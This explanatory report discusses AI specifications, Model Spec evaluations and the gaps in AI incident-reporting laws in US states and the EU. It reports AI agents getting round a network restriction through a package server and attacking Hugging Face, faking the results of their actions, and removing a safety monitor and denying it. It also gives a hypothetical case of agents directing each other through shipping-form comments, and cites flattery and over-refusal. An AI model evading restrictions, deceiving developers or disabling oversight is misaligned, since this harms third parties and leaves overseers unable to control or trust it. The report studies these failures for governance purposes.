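Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can be incomplete as long as it has enough detail for the specification and the system's intended use, and that it should overestimate the possible effects where feasible. This is a good answer for a computer network. If the world model had assumed that the package server could contact any site it was connected to, the verifier would not have approved the tests, even though nobody knew about the server's flaws. The answer is weaker for an agent that writes to people, because an email could lead its reader to do almost anything, and a sufficiently cautious model might rule out sending any email.

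*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn their world models from experience and correct them as they go. The models would be in a form that a verifier can analyse. This approach could make them much easier to build. But an agent can only correct errors that its experience reveals, so the method may not help with the first occurrence of a new kind of event.

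Harm is also hard to specify. A rule like "do not hurt anyone" is harder to write precisely than a rule against outside connections. Dalrymple and colleagues define a specification as a property that people want a system to have. A developer can use several specifications instead of defining all harm at once, but the guarantee then covers only the chosen properties, so a proof about network connections would not have prevented ChatGPT's flattery.

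### Rules in ordinary English

Developers can write rules about honesty or tact in ordinary language even if they can't turn them into conditions a verifier can check. OpenAI's Model Spec is written in English, though *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework". The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* consists mainly of direct instructions to the model, including a chain of command for handling conflicting instructions. OpenAI trains its models to follow these instructions, whereas CaMeL uses an interpreter outside the model to block forbidden actions.

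The company had no release test for its rule against flattery in April 2025. Eleven months later, it published tests covering every policy section of the document. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe 596 short conversations that test 225 clauses. In one conversation, the developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. Another AI model grades each answer. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

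There are fewer than three conversations per clause, and they cover simple everyday requests without tools. The scores therefore provide little evidence about unusual situations or agents. Guo and Wolfe themselves advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for flaws in the rules themselves. They reasoned that models trained on the same rules should give similar answers if the rules are clear. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to choose between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. Twelve models answered, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value.

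On the requests where OpenAI's models disagreed most, all five broke the Model Spec 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. Some of these cases revealed contradictions in the rules. For example, when a question had both dangerous and legitimate uses, answering it could break a safety rule, but refusing could break the rule to assume good intentions. Other cases revealed gaps. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, some models only refused while others also suggested safer ways to protect oneself, and the rules gave no reason to prefer either answer.

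The requests were deliberately difficult, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use. The AI judges also disagreed about what the rules meant, and each pair agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. When a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, one judge approved the answer because it contained nothing false, while another objected to the omissions. Like Hodoscope's maps, this method can miss a problem that all the models share. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although Zhang and colleagues thought the rules required them to write it.

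On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model following instructions only literally will fail when something unexpected happens, but one that decides for itself what people "really" want may override their choices.

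Two additions would cover much of what went wrong in the summer of 2026. Models should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if a task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise. They also should not get around a restriction indirectly, as OpenAI's agents did through the package server. Both rules are broad enough to apply to tricks nobody has seen yet. But Mowshowitz criticises many of the document's new examples because their answers are obvious, so they give a model little help with hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI now lets users override a separate rule about controlling side effects.

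Judgment can help where no rule applies, but only if the model is trustworthy. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rulebook. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Better values might have prevented this, but so would a simple permission limit, set outside the model, that stopped the agent from changing its monitor.

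## Who must report an AI failure that fits no category

Anthropic began searching its stored transcripts in July 2026 because OpenAI had published an account of the attack on Hugging Face. California officials later concluded that the state's AI law had not required OpenAI to report the attack. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have laws on reporting AI incidents, but each law lists the kinds of harm or misbehaviour that count. A failure that has never happened before may not match anything on the list, so these laws can miss it, just as a filter that looks for known failures can.

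### The definition in three American states

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It covers "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report every "critical safety incident" involving these models to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, gives four kinds:

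- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

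A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

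This leaves out some very serious harm. Suppose a chatbot's flattery worsened the delusions of thousands of users and 60 of them died. The developer might not have to report this to the state, because the model would not have built a weapon or evaded anyone's control, and a prosecutor would struggle to call its conduct murder. The developer could also argue that 60 separate deaths are not a single incident.

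The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois adopted the same definition in SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that Illinois also requires yearly outside audits, but these check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so they may not look for a failure that the framework doesn't mention.

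California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours after they determine that an incident has happened, or know enough to reasonably believe that one has. Both states require developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is also hard to update. Every year, a state department must recommend any changes needed to the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but it doesn't have to review this one. In New York, the office that receives the reports must recommend any changes it thinks the whole act needs, starting in 2028.

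### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Two legal researchers, Arnold and Llerena (2026), had been less certain in July. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, they ruled out the three categories that require actual harm and then examined the one about deception.

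They thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, although little was publicly known then about whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests probably didn't apply. A materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest thing to show, because the attack had injured nobody and done limited financial damage.

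METR's later finding that some agents had faked the results of their actions strengthened the case that the agents had been deceptive, but it didn't settle the question of risk. Agents that run commands on another company's servers without human direction are close to the unsupervised cyberattack the law describes, but the law also requires a connection to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI would have had 15 days to decide a question lawyers could reasonably disagree on. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer shouldn't need to know what an incident means before reporting it, because reports are supposed to help people find that out.

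The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That limit is sensible for a stolen laptop or a leaked password, but it is harder to defend here because the models themselves carried out the attack.

The length of the deadline could also have mattered. If OpenAI's staff had treated the port sweep of 27 June as reportable, New York's 72-hour deadline would have been 30 June, while California's would have been 12 July, the day after the break-in at Hugging Face began. An early report might have led an official to ask why the tests were still running, though the report alone would not have stopped them.

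OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still listed better reporting of serious incidents among California's needs.

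### What Europe requires

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
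- serious harm to property or the environment

The usual deadline is 15 days, but it is ten days for a death and two days for disruption of infrastructure. This definition is much broader than the American one because a single death or case of illegal discrimination can be enough, but it still requires one of the listed harms to have happened.

Article 73 will probably have little effect for some time. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

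Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines similar to those in Article 73 and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and cases where a model copies its own weights out of the company. The attack on Hugging Face fits this category better than anything in the American definition. But most of the agents ran on an unreleased model, and the Act's duties mainly concern models on the European market, so it is uncertain whether even these rules required a report.

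### A near miss that none of these laws covers

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but didn't. An invented example shows how the laws treat a near miss.

Suppose an agent built on a frontier model orders medicine for a chain of pharmacies. It starts writing requests in the comments box of shipping forms to get its deliveries sooner, and the delivery company's agent reads and obeys them. Nobody has seen agents from different companies direct each other this way. One request diverts a hospital's insulin to a pharmacy, but a warehouse worker notices the odd address and cancels the shipment before it leaves. No patient misses a dose, and the agent never hid what it was doing.

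| Rules | Report due? | What would have to be different |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | A patient is injured or dies, and this counts as loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | The same |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | No | A patient suffers serious harm, and the agent counts as high-risk |
| EU code of practice | No | A patient suffers serious harm |

The 24-hour rule in the American laws applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so it doesn't cover this one, even though missing insulin can kill. Large developers must also send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, but these cover only risks from using their models internally. The event wouldn't belong in those summaries because the pharmacies are customers.

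### Who hears about a report

Even a required report may not reach the people who could use it. In California and New York, incident reports are exempt from public-records laws. Officials may share them with other parts of government, and the state offices must publish yearly summaries that combine the details and leave out names. Neither state's reporting law requires the office to warn other developers.

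If OpenAI had sent California a confidential report in July and published nothing, Anthropic might not have learned of the attack until the first yearly summary in January 2027. Even then, Anthropic would not have known from a count of incidents to search its tests for unexpected internet access. A useful warning has to describe the failure's signature in enough detail for others to search for it.

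The required reports contain little detail. A developer must give the date, a short description, whether the incident involved internal use, and the reasons it qualifies. The developer can give those reasons only after finding a category for the incident.

### Reporting what is unexpected

Arnold and Llerena propose that the duty to report should depend on how much the government or the public would learn from an event. Unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields, and failures of safety or security would all be candidates. The pharmacy case would qualify because it was unexpected. They also want regulators to be able to revise the list, because some events will no longer be worth reporting once people understand them well.

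"Unexpected" is a vague standard, and a company that wanted to avoid reporting could claim to have expected almost any failure. A regulator could reduce this problem by treating a failure as unexpected unless the company can show an earlier description of it or a test for it.

Outsiders can also find failures. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three changes to how they report them. First, outsiders would use a standard report that gives the model's version, a description of the flaw and the information needed to reproduce it. Second, developers would invite these reports and promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their systems in good faith. Third, a shared system would send each report to everyone it may affect, since a trick that works on one company's model often works on others.

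Their definition of a flaw includes behaviour that breaks an implicit policy, so a reporter doesn't need to find a written rule that the model broke. The delivery company could report the comments box without waiting for a patient to be hurt. Under the shared system, its report would go to the developers of both agents. But legal protection and standard forms only help people who have noticed a flaw. Outside researchers couldn't have found OpenAI's message board in June, because it was on the company's internal server.

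### How aviation collects near misses

Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers in the United States have been able to send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. They describe in their own words anything they thought was unsafe, so an event doesn't have to fit a category. NASA runs the system and removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

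NASA has no power to punish pilots, which makes it easier for them to be candid. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems both help people learn from incidents and hold those responsible to account. People are less likely to volunteer information to an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that the two goals may need separate systems.

They also recommend collecting reports from several groups. The FAA itself runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of aviation worker. One study they cite estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Bird strikes are easy to recognise, however, so the share reported would probably be much lower for a kind of failure nobody had seen before.

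Confidentiality would be harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might have made the same mistake, but only a few companies build frontier models, and the details of a new failure could easily reveal which one was responsible. A confidential reporting system for AI might work better for individual employees than for companies. It would also need a rule for cases where an employee's confidential report reveals something the company should have reported itself.

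### Objections to wider reporting

A broader duty could produce more reports than officials can read. Anthropic's backlog of software flaws shows how quickly this can happen, but a short notice takes much less work to check than a software flaw. If ten developers each reported 20 unexpected events a month, an office would receive 2,400 a year. At half an hour each, reading them would take 1,200 hours, less than one full-time job. The public could send far more reports, but California's law already lets officials choose which of those to review. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers could report less urgent events periodically and send fuller details after dealing with the problem.

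Companies also worry about trade secrets. The exemptions from public-records laws partly address this concern, but they stop other developers from learning from the reports. A regulator could keep the full report confidential and circulate only a signature. For example, the signature "Agents reached the internet through a server that installs software" would have shown other companies where to look without revealing how OpenAI trained its model.

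Reports can also help attackers. Software disclosure deadlines exist because both publishing a flaw and keeping it secret carry this risk. Warning developers before the public would give them time to act, although a warning sent to dozens of companies is more likely to leak. A collection of unfixed flaws would also attract thieves. The risk is greatest for tricks that anyone could use against a public model. It is lower for many of the failures in 2026, since an outsider gains little from knowing that a company's test agents leave each other notes.

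A duty to report may also discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company can avoid reporting by assessing less if reporting depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments. They therefore recommend minimum requirements. Protecting companies from penalties would also help, but the protection should cover the failure and not a decision to hide it.

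### Governments and outside evaluators

Governments can also tell each other about a failure through channels that have no legal definition of an incident. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could be valuable if one country's AI agents attacked systems in the other and officials had to establish quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. But if a developer has no duty to report an unfamiliar failure to its own government, that government may not know enough to tell the other anything.

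Outside evaluators can hear about a problem earlier, while employees are still unsure what it means. A dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain this route can be. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

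The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three warned that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals were discouraging staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. Both could be partly true, since someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still disclose more than the employer allows. Either way, the dispute may make other employees more cautious. An employee with firm evidence of a known danger can ask for permission to share it, while one who has only noticed something odd may decide reporting it isn't worth the risk.

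As enacted, SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not those who report to an outside evaluator. A company can fill this gap by stating in writing what staff may tell evaluators, as Anthropic did when it gave employees permission to share confidential information with METR.
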